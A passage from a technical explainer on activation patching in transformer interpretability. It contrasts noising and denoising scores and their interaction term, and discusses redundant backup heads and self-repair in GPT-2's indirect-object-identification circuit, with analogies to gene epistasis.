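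Epidemiologists define mediated interaction by the same four terms, as in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, but they name the other quantities less consistently. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" keeps the treatment at its reference value and changes only the mediator. If the corrupted prompt is the reference, this is denoising, which is PIE here. The same name can therefore refer to opposite patches, so a reader has to check which run receives the patch.

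Both scores need a real corrupted prompt. The mean ablation that Wang and colleagues used inserts an average that no prompt produces, so there is no corrupted run to denoise, and PIE and INT are undefined. Scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small both ways takes 290 runs per prompt pair, far fewer than ablating every pair of heads.

### Every component has a bypass

A component could avoid this problem only if all the information about the prompt passed through it. That never happens in a transformer, because each component adds its output to a residual stream that also continues around it. For an MLP, this bypass is the stream it takes as input, and for an attention head, it is the stream from earlier layers plus the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. Everything later in the network takes the sum as input and has no separate access to M's contribution.

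Noising and denoising thus make the same change to M's output, in opposite directions, but add it to different sums. If M's clean output adds a signal in favour of "Mary", the signal's effect depends on what the bypass already carries and on how later layers respond to the two together.

### Gates under noising and denoising

The OR and AND gates from the previous section show how much the two scores can differ. Noising one input of an OR gate doesn't change the output, because the other input is still clean, while denoising one input restores the output fully. The reverse is true of an AND gate.

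| Two inputs | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT | Interaction between two ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Additive, half each | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

Noising therefore misses the members of an OR gate, and denoising misses the members of an AND gate. The last two columns have opposite signs by construction. If we treat the bypass as a second component and ablate it by swapping in its corrupted state, the interaction formula gives $Y(c,x) + Y(x,c) - Y(x,x) - Y(c,c)$, which is minus INT. A redundant component therefore has a negative INT but a positive interaction with its partner.

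The pattern is the same with three inputs. In a three-way OR gate, ablating one or two inputs has no effect, but denoising reveals every member because it starts from a state in which all three are corrupted. Each member again has an INT of −1, and each member of a three-way AND gate has an INT of +1. For parallel inputs like these, INT is minus the sum of the interactions of every order that include the component. Its sign therefore does not flip as inputs are added, but INT also cannot identify the component's partners.

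A high denoising score may reflect a whole chain of earlier components that ends in the one being patched. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, but denoising finds only the neuron. The head's output and the embedding of "Peace" form an AND gate, so restoring only one of them does not help. Restoring the neuron's output does help, because its saved value already reflects both clean inputs.

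Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement between the scores to sort a circuit's connections. They build one circuit by noising and another of equal size by denoising. They label connections that appear only in the noising circuit as AND, those only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those in both as ADDER, meaning that the inputs add up. They test the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and clearly more for ADDER gates. Removing one connection did little for OR gates.

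The OR gates that Chen and colleagues found almost always joined heads with the same role in the IOI circuit, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different roles, as expected if the labels are right. But the sorting depends on matching the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, additive connections that narrowly missed the denoising circuit get labeled AND.

OR gates also make some automated searches unstable. A greedy search noises connections one after another and discards each one that seems unnecessary. It discards the first input to an OR gate that it tests, then keeps the second because that input has become essential. The order of the search alone determines which input appears in the final circuit.

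### How large the interaction can be

Let $\Psi$ be the function that takes the residual stream just after M has written to it and returns the behaviour measure. Let $z'$ be the value of that stream in the corrupted run, $\delta_M$ the change in M's output from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and $\delta_B$ the same change for the bypass. Then

$$\text{NIE} = \Psi(z' + \delta_B + \delta_M) - \Psi(z' + \delta_B), \qquad \text{PIE} = \Psi(z' + \delta_M) - \Psi(z')$$

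Both scores measure what happens when the stream moves by $\delta_M$, but from different starting points that lie $\delta_B$ apart. The four points form a parallelogram. INT is the amount by which the slope of $\Psi$ along $\delta_M$ changes on the way from one starting point to the other, added up over the parallelogram. Integrating twice gives

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z}\|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

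where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$ averaged over the parallelogram, and the maximum is the strongest curvature anywhere in it. A case with a single number in the stream makes this concrete. If $\Psi(z) = z^2$, $z' = 0$, $\delta_M = 1$ and $\delta_B = 3$, the four outputs are 0, 1, 9 and 16. Denoising gives 1, noising gives 7, and INT is 6, which is the second derivative, 2, times the two movements.

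INT is zero if either M's output or the bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if $\Psi$ is affine, meaning linear apart from a constant, because the slope is then the same everywhere. More generally, it is zero whenever the contributions of M and the bypass add. The bound is only an upper limit, so INT can be small even when both movements are large. This can happen if the function curves in other directions, or if it curves one way in part of the parallelogram and the opposite way elsewhere.

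The attention heads in the last layer of GPT-2 small fit this account. Only one MLP and the final layer norm lie between them and the logits, so little curvature can arise. The three last-layer heads in the IOI circuit have INTs between +0.002 and +0.021 logits, even though one of them, negative name mover 11.10, has an effect of −0.83. Earlier in the network, some INTs exceed 2.

The result also explains an early observation in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a study of gender bias in GPT-2. For the ten attention heads with the largest indirect effects, direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. This holds exactly in a linear model, but GPT-2 is far from linear, so the paper had to add a condition of no interaction to justify the sum. By the curvature bound, this condition should hold approximately when the function is nearly affine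 over the range that the prompts cover, or when the prompts move the activations only a little.

### Agreement between the two rankings

This matters less in practice if the two scores rank components in the same order. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* compares the two orders with a rank correlation, which is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | Rank correlation between NIE and PIE |
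|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, symmetric token replacement | 0.919 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI in GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |

A researcher studying subject-verb agreement could use either score and reach the same conclusions. But for IOI in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, one ranking barely predicts the other.

The second and third rows use the same task but different corrupted prompts. Symmetric token replacement swaps a token for a similar one and keeps the form of the prompt, while the ABC prompts use three unrelated names, which also removes the repetition. Interaction therefore depends partly on the chosen pair of prompts.

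Prompts with less interaction are not necessarily better. Under symmetric token replacement, noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with the ABC prompts. The disagreement disappears because the heads that caused it have dropped out of the ranking. They probably drop out because the replacement leaves a repeated name in the sentence, so the heads that detect repetition produce nearly the same output on both prompts. By the bound, a component whose output does not change has no INT, but it has no NIE or PIE either.

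Compiled transformers behave differently from trained ones. The tool Tracr compiles human-written programs directly into transformer weights, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found INT to be zero in 99 of 129 compiled programs. So although every transformer has the bypass, whether it produces an interaction depends on what the weights compute. Compiled models are popular test cases because their mechanisms are known exactly, but they are too easy for this problem, since a method that confuses PIE with NIE will usually still give the right answer on them.

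### Which heads each score misranks

The labelled heads of the IOI circuit show what the disagreement is. The scores below are in logits, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs, each with a normal IOI prompt and an ABC prompt. The number in brackets is the head's rank among all 144 heads.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
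| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | +0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
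| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Inserting the clean output of name mover 9.9 into a corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Removing the same output from a clean run (noising) lowers it by only 0.294. Noising alone therefore makes 9.9, the most powerful name mover in the model, look like a minor component, and it makes name mover 9.6 look harmful. Noising also underrates the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, which rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising.

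Denoising misses heads at the other end of the circuit. All nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads rank in the top 26 under noising, but only 5.5 does under denoising, at 19th. These heads respond to a repeated name, and an ABC prompt has none. An ABC prompt also doesn't normally contain "Mary", so the name movers have nothing useful to copy even if the signal about where to attend is perfectly restored. The S-Inhibition heads rank lower under denoising for the same reason, and 8.6 drops from first place to 133rd.

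The 26 heads that score highest by noising include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, and the 26 that score highest by denoising include 14. Together the two lists cover 23. Both scores place the remaining three (the two negative name movers and backup head 11.2, which also favours the wrong name) among the four lowest-scoring heads in the model, so a search for large negative effects will find them. Running both scores therefore finds more of the circuit than running one, but produces a longer list of candidates.

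These are averages, and individual prompts vary widely around them. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the mean. With 1,000 pairs the means are still precise, but a researcher who patches only a few prompts could get a rather different ranking.

### Nuisance or diagnostic

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* argues that researchers should report INT and use it as a diagnostic, rather than treat it as contamination and remove it. A large INT means that a component's importance depends on the rest of the model and on the prompt, and that a ranking by single patches may have missed something. In the IOI results, reporting PIE alone, which excludes INT by definition, loses the first half of the circuit, and choosing prompts that produce little interaction hides the induction heads.

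This argument follows *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which gives medical cases where the interaction is the mechanism. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but only if the reflux continues, because the damage is reversible. A high dose of radiation, by contrast, can damage the gonads permanently and cause infertility long after the exposure has ended. Reflux acts through mediated interaction and radiation through a pure indirect effect, a difference that would matter to a doctor. An induction head resembles the reflux case, because its output matters only while the rest of the model is processing a sentence with a repeated name.

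INT and PIE together sort the IOI heads into recognisable types. The name movers and most backups have a negative INT. The heads that detect repetition have a positive INT and almost no PIE. The negative name movers have a positive INT and a strongly negative PIE, which means they do harm, but somewhat less in the clean run. The sign of INT is not enough by itself, because it is positive both for heads the circuit needs and for heads that work against it.

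The evidence for INT as a diagnostic comes mostly from this one circuit, whose groups of heads have clearly separate functions that other researchers had already established. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* acknowledges that INT would mix many relationships and be hard to interpret where functions are spread over many components. INT is well supported as a warning that a patch's measured effect includes interaction, and it takes little compute, but it is largely untested as a way to discover what a head does in an unfamiliar model.

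INT also doesn't identify which other component is involved, because the whole bypass changes at once. Finding that component requires changing one specific component at a time alongside M. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how much single patches leave undetermined. Their calculation assumes that one number summarises the output of each of five heads, that each head's output depends linearly on the earlier ones, and that the logit difference is a cubic polynomial in the five numbers. The polynomial has 56 coefficients, and patching the heads one at a time can determine at most 16 combinations of them, so at least 40 of the 56 dimensions (71.4%) remain undetermined. With two heads, the undetermined share is 30%.

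Real activations are less tidy than that. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found no such cubic interaction that single patches missed completely. But single patches gave only weak evidence about the interaction identified by theory. In 171 of the runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger when they patched both sites than when they patched one.

Kadu and colleagues then measured an interaction directly, for pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a name mover in the IOI circuit. They used the same four-term subtraction as INT, with the S-Inhibition head in place of the bypass and both heads' outputs set to chosen values. In a typical run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its usual size, though single combinations reached 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met its criteria for a small interaction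 in all eight templates. They still call the result exploratory, because the planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive.

This seems hard to reconcile with an INT of +1.236 for S-Inhibition head 8.6. The results differ because forcing the name mover's output prevents it from responding to the S-Inhibition head, whereas the name mover recomputes its output in the runs used to calculate INT. The two heads' outputs nearly add once both have been computed, so any large interaction between them must arise earlier, when the S-Inhibition head changes what the name mover attends to and writes.

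## Redundant components and self-repair

The two DNABERT-2 rows from the first section come close to synthetic lethality, in which a cell can survive the loss of either of two genes but not both. *Structure is not mechanism* hid some of the tokens in 256 stretches of the human genome and measured how well the model predicted them. Ablating the rows separately raised the loss by 0.0218 and 0.0064, while ablating both raised it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum. The interaction of +2.0118 accounts for almost all of the joint damage, and it is hard to tell from the single ablations that either row matters.

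Redundancy is usually less complete than this. In the greater-than task, the interaction between MLP1 and MLP2 is +0.216 logits, about a fifth of their joint effect, so the compensation is only partial. The interaction formula doesn't show which layer compensates for the other, but their order does. MLP1 runs first, so removing MLP2 doesn't change its output. Only MLP2 and the layers after it can compensate for the loss of MLP1.

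The amount of redundancy can also differ between networks with the same architecture and task. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) trained transformers on a sorting task with ten random seeds, then ablated components whose importance a gradient-based score overstates. Ablating them one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. With one seed, the single ablations did not lower accuracy, but the joint ablation removed all 73 points of it. With another, the single ablations lowered accuracy by 9 points and the joint ablation by 14. Some of the single ablations may have done damage too small to change an answer.

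Larger groups behave similarly. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) used the weights of GPT-2 to sort its attention heads into communities. Ablating one whole community, which included five induction heads, did far more damage than would be expected from ablating its parts separately.

Some papers use "redundancy" for the opposite result, a joint effect smaller than the sum of the single effects. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in a collider. It calls this result redundancy because each head partly compensates when the other is masked. But such compensation makes the single effects small, which would push the joint effect above the sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses the word in the same way. It ablated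 features of a cell-biology model in threes and found that 94.1% of 5,000 effects were smaller than the sum and seven were larger. Once two features were gone, removing the third usually changed almost nothing.

These features have overlapping effects, but they do not back each other up, because in the cell model the first loss did the damage and the last added little. Redundancy here always means the backup pattern, in which the first loss does little damage and the last does a lot, giving a positive interaction.

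### The backup heads of the IOI circuit

The best-studied backups in a language model are the eight backup name movers of the IOI circuit. Gong and colleagues set the outputs of these eight and the three name movers to zero. The intact model's logit difference on their prompts was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
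| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Within each group, the effects of ablating heads roughly add, and the total exceeds the sum only when both groups are ablated. If we treat each group as a single component, the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72 logits. Ablating the backups lowers the logit difference by 0.30 in the intact model but by 1.02 once the name movers are ablated. The result is milder than synthetic lethality, since about half of the original logit difference remains after ablating all eleven heads.

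Only some of the eight heads contribute to this. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured each backup's effect in the intact model and again after ablating the three name movers. The replacement outputs came from prompts with three unrelated names. The last row of the table adds negative name mover 10.7 for comparison.

| Head | Effect in intact model | Effect without name movers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
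| 11.2 | −0.359 | +0.237 | +0.596 |
| 10.2 | +0.052 | +0.312 | +0.260 |
| 10.6 | +0.177 | +0.274 | +0.097 |
| 11.9 | +0.045 | +0.111 | +0.066 |
| 9.7 | +0.336 | +0.364 | +0.028 |
| 10.1 | +0.110 | +0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.10 | +0.113 | +0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | +0.27 | +1.52 |

Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 are labelled as backups, but they have about the same effect with or without the name movers, so they fail the test that removing a backup should do more damage once another component is gone. The way Wang and colleagues chose the group allows this. They took the eight heads outside the other groups whose direct effect on the logit difference exceeded a threshold of 2% after the name movers were knocked out. That rule selects heads that matter after the knockout, including heads that mattered just as much before it.

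Ablating the name movers cannot change the outputs of heads 9.0 and 9.7, because these heads run in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9 in the same layer and come before the remaining name mover, 10.0. Any change in the effects of 9.0 and 9.7 therefore has to come from later layers.

Looking for heads that do the same job as the primary ones would have been a poor way to find the backups in this circuit. Four of the eight backups behave like name movers (10.10, 10.6, 10.1 and 9.0), but these include the three that barely change. Of the two that change most, head 10.2 attends equally to both names and raises the logits of both, and head 11.2 favours the wrong name in the intact model.

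Head 11.2 would also be easy to miss in a test of pairs. Ablating 9.9, the strongest name mover, changes 11.2's effect by only 0.008 logits, while ablating all three name movers together changes it by 0.596. Either 11.2 responds mostly to the other two name movers, or it responds only when several are missing.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers distinguish two ways an effect can survive the loss of one of its causes. In overdetermination, several causes operate at once and each is sufficient, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and a backup would produce it if the first failed, as with a generator that starts only when the mains supply fails. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most causal methods in interpretability rest on a counterfactual idea of causation, which David Hume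 stated in 1748 and David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this view, event B depends on event A if B would not have happened without A. An ablation tests for this dependence, so it can miss a cause when another would have been enough to produce the effect. Mueller classes the backup heads as preemption.

Double ablation cannot distinguish overdetermination from preemption, because both behave like an OR gate. When only the primary component is ablated, the backup's own output changes under preemption but stays the same under overdetermination, because there the backup was already contributing. A researcher can compare the backup's output in that run with its output in the intact model, or can ablate the primary component while holding the backup's output at its intact value. If the behaviour fails with the backup held fixed, its survival in the ordinary ablation depended on the backup's response.

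Gong and colleagues ran this second test on the IOI circuit. With the name movers ablated, holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model caused a further loss of 0.57 logits. Some of the rescue therefore depends on the backups responding to the ablation, which supports Mueller's classification for the group as a whole. The control is rather noisy, though. Holding eight random heads fixed caused an average loss of 0.27 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so some random groups caused nearly as large a loss as the backups.

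Measuring effects in logits gives another reason to expect preemption among these late heads. Apart from the effect of layer norm, their direct contributions to the logit difference add up. If several heads wrote the same answer in parallel and no component responded to the ablations, ablating the heads together would change the logit difference by the sum of their individual effects. A large positive interaction in logits therefore suggests that some component's output changed. Overdetermination produces a positive interaction only if a later step saturates, so that one copy of a signal works almost as well as two.

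The DNABERT-2 pair looks more like overdetermination. The layer 9 MLP computes both rows in parallel, so neither can compensate when the other is removed. The interaction must arise in the layers that receive their outputs, or in the curvature of the loss. A later component may still compensate for either row, so preemption by a third component remains possible.

Duplicate genes can compensate for each other's loss in two ways. Both copies may be active all the time and share a function, so that one alone makes enough protein. Or one copy may be nearly silent until the other is lost, when the cell raises its expression. Geneticists can distinguish these cases by measuring the surviving copy's expression in the single mutant, just as an interpretability researcher would record a backup head's output after an ablation. Duplicates also tend to diverge as they evolve. A copy can cover for its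 partner in one environment and fail to in another, so a synthetic lethal pair need not have identical functions. Similarly, a backup head need not do the same thing as the head it compensates for. Head 10.2, for example, supports the right answer after a knockout without doing what a name mover does.

### How later components compensate

Self-repair is the general term for later components compensating for an ablated one within a single run of the network. After Wang and colleagues found the backup heads, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, in *The Hydra Effect*. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the highest-scoring token.

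That second finding suggests a simple mechanism. Suppose that earlier components give the right token a lead of 4 logits, and that a late layer subtracts a quarter of whatever lead it receives, leaving 3. Ablating an earlier component that supplied 2 of the 4 reduces the lead reaching the late layer to 2. The layer then subtracts 0.5, leaving a final lead of 1.5. The ablation has therefore reduced the final lead by 1.5 logits instead of 2. The late layer subtracts the same fraction in both runs, but an observer comparing them would see its contribution rise from −1 to −0.5 and might conclude that it had changed its behavior to compensate for the ablation.

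Negative name mover 10.7 works in much this way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that it lowers the score of a token the model is already about to predict if that token appeared earlier in the text. In an IOI prompt, the name movers make "Mary" the likely answer and 10.7 pushes "Mary" back down. Without the name movers, 10.7 has less to push down, so its effect goes from −1.25 logits in the intact model to +0.27, a larger change than in any of the eight backups.

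*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found two further contributors to self-repair. One is a sparse set of late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The other is the final layer norm, which can scale up the remaining outputs when one is removed. If removing a head shrinks the residual stream from a size of 10 to 9, every remaining contribution grows by a ninth. Components that added 1.8 to the logit difference then add 2.0, even though their outputs before the layer norm are unchanged. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

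The layer norm seems to be a minor factor in the IOI circuit's self-repair. Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with every layer norm's scale fixed at its value in the intact run. The documented backups kept 81% of the growth in their effects. Other heads lost more, so the backups stood out more clearly.

Gong and colleagues also recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference through its own term in the final sum.

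| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

Ablating the name movers removed 2.52 logits of direct contribution, but the logit difference fell by only 0.28. The documented backups supplied just under half of the compensation. The rest came from other heads, including the two negative name movers, whose combined contribution had lowered the logit difference before the ablation and no longer did afterward. The standard account, in which backups take over from the name movers, therefore omits at least half of the compensation.

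### The dose law

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reject Rushing and Nanda's conclusion and propose one explanation for self-repair. They argue that the components that seem to respond to an ablation were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model, and that the ablation releases this opposition without recruiting any other components.

Ahmad and colleagues reason that earlier studies could not have detected this, because an ablation compares only two states. Those two measurements can be the same whether a second component switches on when the first fails or always responds in proportion to the first's signal. Telling these cases apart requires testing intermediate strengths, which they call doses.

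Their main task asks a model whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the asserted fact. They measure behaviour as the logit for the correct verdict minus the logit for the incorrect one. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, one or two MLP neurons account for 53% to 57% of the total effect. These neurons are the core, and every experiment begins by changing their activation.

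Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a prompt and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. If a researcher sets the activation to some value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's activation. A dose of 0 puts it halfway between the two, where it carries no information about the verdict. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so that $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$. Setting it to 2 is a dose of 0. Zero ablation is a dose of −2, which reverses the signal instead of removing it. It pushes the activation past its value on the false statement, so the signal for the wrong verdict is stronger than it is on the false statement itself. On the false statement, zero ablation is a dose of +2 and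 strengthens the correct signal.

For each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the effect of a later component $r$, such as a single neuron or one channel of an attention head. They set the core to the dose, replaced $r$'s activation with its value on the partner prompt (with the partner's core at the mirror-image setting), and recorded the fall in the margin. For doses between −1 and +1, they report that this effect lies close to a straight line:

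$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the component's effect when the core carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly its effect depends on the core. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. One neuron in Mistral's last layer has an average $\text{own}_r$ of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. Its effect in the intact model is −0.79, so it works against the right verdict. Its effect is −0.39 when the core's signal is removed, and about zero at a dose of −1. Removing the signal thus makes the neuron 0.40 less harmful, which a study with only two measurements would record as repair.

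Since $E_r(\lambda) - E_r(1) = \gamma_r(\lambda - 1)$, removing the core's signal changes $r$'s effect by $-\gamma_r$. This change plays the same role as the interaction between two ablations. It is positive for both a counterweight and a backup.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components downstream of a core, and 68 passed their test for the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. A component passes if its slope is reliably different from zero, even if a straight line fits it poorly. Of the 13 that fail, seven have slopes near zero and six narrowly miss the statistical cutoff. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen components that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions are weak evidence about the rest of the network.

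The evidence for the straight line comes from a separate test, in which each line was fitted to the effects at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then used to predict the effects at +½ and −½. The lines missed by a median of 9% of each component's range and explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A quadratic curve predicted the same points better, so the response bends slightly. Past a dose of −1, the response levels off and the linear law no longer holds. The results are good evidence that these components respond gradually, but weaker evidence that a line is the right description.

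Another result supports the idea that the coupling exists before any ablation. Using only the weights, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions each later component is sensitive to. The slope tended to be steeper when the match was closer, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match doesn't predict the slope's sign or exact size. It also correlates about equally well with the component's effect in the intact model, so it may not measure the coupling specifically.

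Differences in dose could also explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. In resample ablation, a replacement from a prompt with the same verdict gives a dose near +1 and changes almost nothing, while a replacement from a prompt with the opposite verdict gives a dose near −1. A researcher who treats both as removing the component will find that self-repair varies a lot from draw to draw. Mean ablation has the same problem on a smaller scale. For name mover 9.6 in the IOI circuit, the dose averages near 0 but falls outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs.

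### Testing the law on the backup heads

Ahmad and colleagues ran the same experiment on GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped. Ten heads in layers 10 and 11 could respond. Seven of them followed the law, under a test that now also required the response to be nearly linear, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, followed by 11.2 at −0.127 and 10.2 at −0.084.

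These three heads also change the most, in the same order, in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, which used a different intervention. In both studies, 10.1 and 10.10 hardly respond. The results differ for 10.6, whose effect rises by 0.097 logits in one study and is flat in the other. Overall, though, both studies are consistent with Gong and colleagues' accounting, in which much of the self-repair in this circuit comes from heads that stop suppressing the right name.

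The clearest exception to the law was 11.10, the other negative name mover, whose response fell and then rose. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the core affected 11.10 mainly through 10.7. When they controlled 10.7 along with the core, 11.10's response became nearly straight, with a slope of −0.27. The exception therefore came from 10.7's effect on 11.10.

The word "opposition" fits some of these heads better than others. Head 10.7 opposes the right answer in the intact model, and removing the name movers ends that. Head 10.2 has a negative slope, so Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight, but it supports the right answer even in the intact model (+0.052), and more strongly without the name movers (+0.312). If the response is a straight line, saying that the ablation released a standing coupling of −0.26 is equivalent to saying that the head increased its support by 0.26. The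 law does rule out a head that does not respond to the name movers' signal until it falls below some threshold.

### Dormant backups

A dormant backup is a component that has no effect in the intact model and becomes important after a loss. At first sight it seems to be exactly what Ahmad and colleagues deny. Gong and colleagues give a minimal example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary component is present and 0 when it is gone, and let $b$ be 1 when the backup is present and 0 when it is ablated. Suppose that the right answer receives a signal of

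$$q + (1 - q)\,b.$$

When $q = 1$, the signal is 1 whatever $b$ is, so neither ablating the backup nor slightly changing $b$ has any effect, and a gradient would not detect the backup. When $q = 0$, the signal is $b$, so the behaviour depends entirely on the backup. Gong and colleagues use this example to prove that single-component scores from the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

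Yet this backup fits the dose law exactly. If $q$ can take values between 0 and 1, the backup's effect is $1 - q$, which in the law's notation, with $\lambda = q$, is a straight line with intercept +1 and slope −1. The two cancel at $\lambda = 1$, so the backup looks inert in the intact model. Weakening the primary component by a tenth would reveal a tenth of the backup's effect. Dormancy by itself is therefore no evidence against the law. The coupling is there from the start, as Ahmad and colleagues claim, but there is no opposition to release, because the backup's effect in the intact model is zero.

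A backup with a threshold is a difficult case for Ahmad and colleagues. It would stay inactive while the primary component weakens and switch on only when the primary is nearly gone, so its slope near the intact state would be zero. They acknowledge that this "would be genuine gating, and nothing here rules it out". They were also unlikely to find one, since they tested a few dozen components per model, on one kind of question and at one token position, with the IOI circuit as the only other task. Their evidence also doesn't settle whether the layer-level compensation in Chinchilla works the same way.

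Gong and colleagues tested intermediate strengths for the documented IOI backups, though to make a different point. They scaled down the outputs of all three name movers in steps and measured the average effect of ablating one backup.

| Name movers' output removed | Logit difference | Average effect of one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.076 |
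| 75% | 2.398 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 0.104 |

The backups' average effect rises by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step, with no sign of a threshold. Gong and colleagues describe this as graded recruitment, but the dose law also predicts it. The main weakness is that the average could rise just as smoothly if individual heads switched on at different strengths, so a test for thresholds would have to plot each head separately.

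## Serial dependence, suppression and what the sign of an interaction can show

When one component backs up another, ablating both does more damage than the two single ablations added together. If one component instead works by passing information to another, ablating both should do less than that total, because the first ablation already removes part of what the second component contributes. Geneticists use this overlap to work out the order in which genes act, a method called epistasis analysis, where "epistasis" has Bateson's sense of one mutation masking another.

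### Ordering genes by masking

Yeast cells that are short of nitrogen can grow down into the agar beneath them. The gene *FLO11* promotes this invasion, and the gene *SFL1* represses *FLO11*. Cells without *SFL1* invade more than normal and cells without *FLO11* invade less. Cells that lack both invade as little as cells that lack only *FLO11*, because losing the repressor has no effect when the gene it represses is already missing. *Derivation of genetic interaction networks from quantitative phenotype data* (Drees, Thorsson and colleagues, 2005) uses this pair as its worked example.

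In 1992, Avery and Wasserman published rules for such inferences in pathways where a signal switches genes fully on or off. Phenix and colleagues restate them for gene deletions. Each deletion must change the trait in only one signal state, on or off. If the two deletions change the trait in opposite states and one masks the other, the gene whose deletion is masked is upstream and represses the downstream gene. If they change it in the same state, the gene whose deletion is masked is downstream and the upstream gene activates it.

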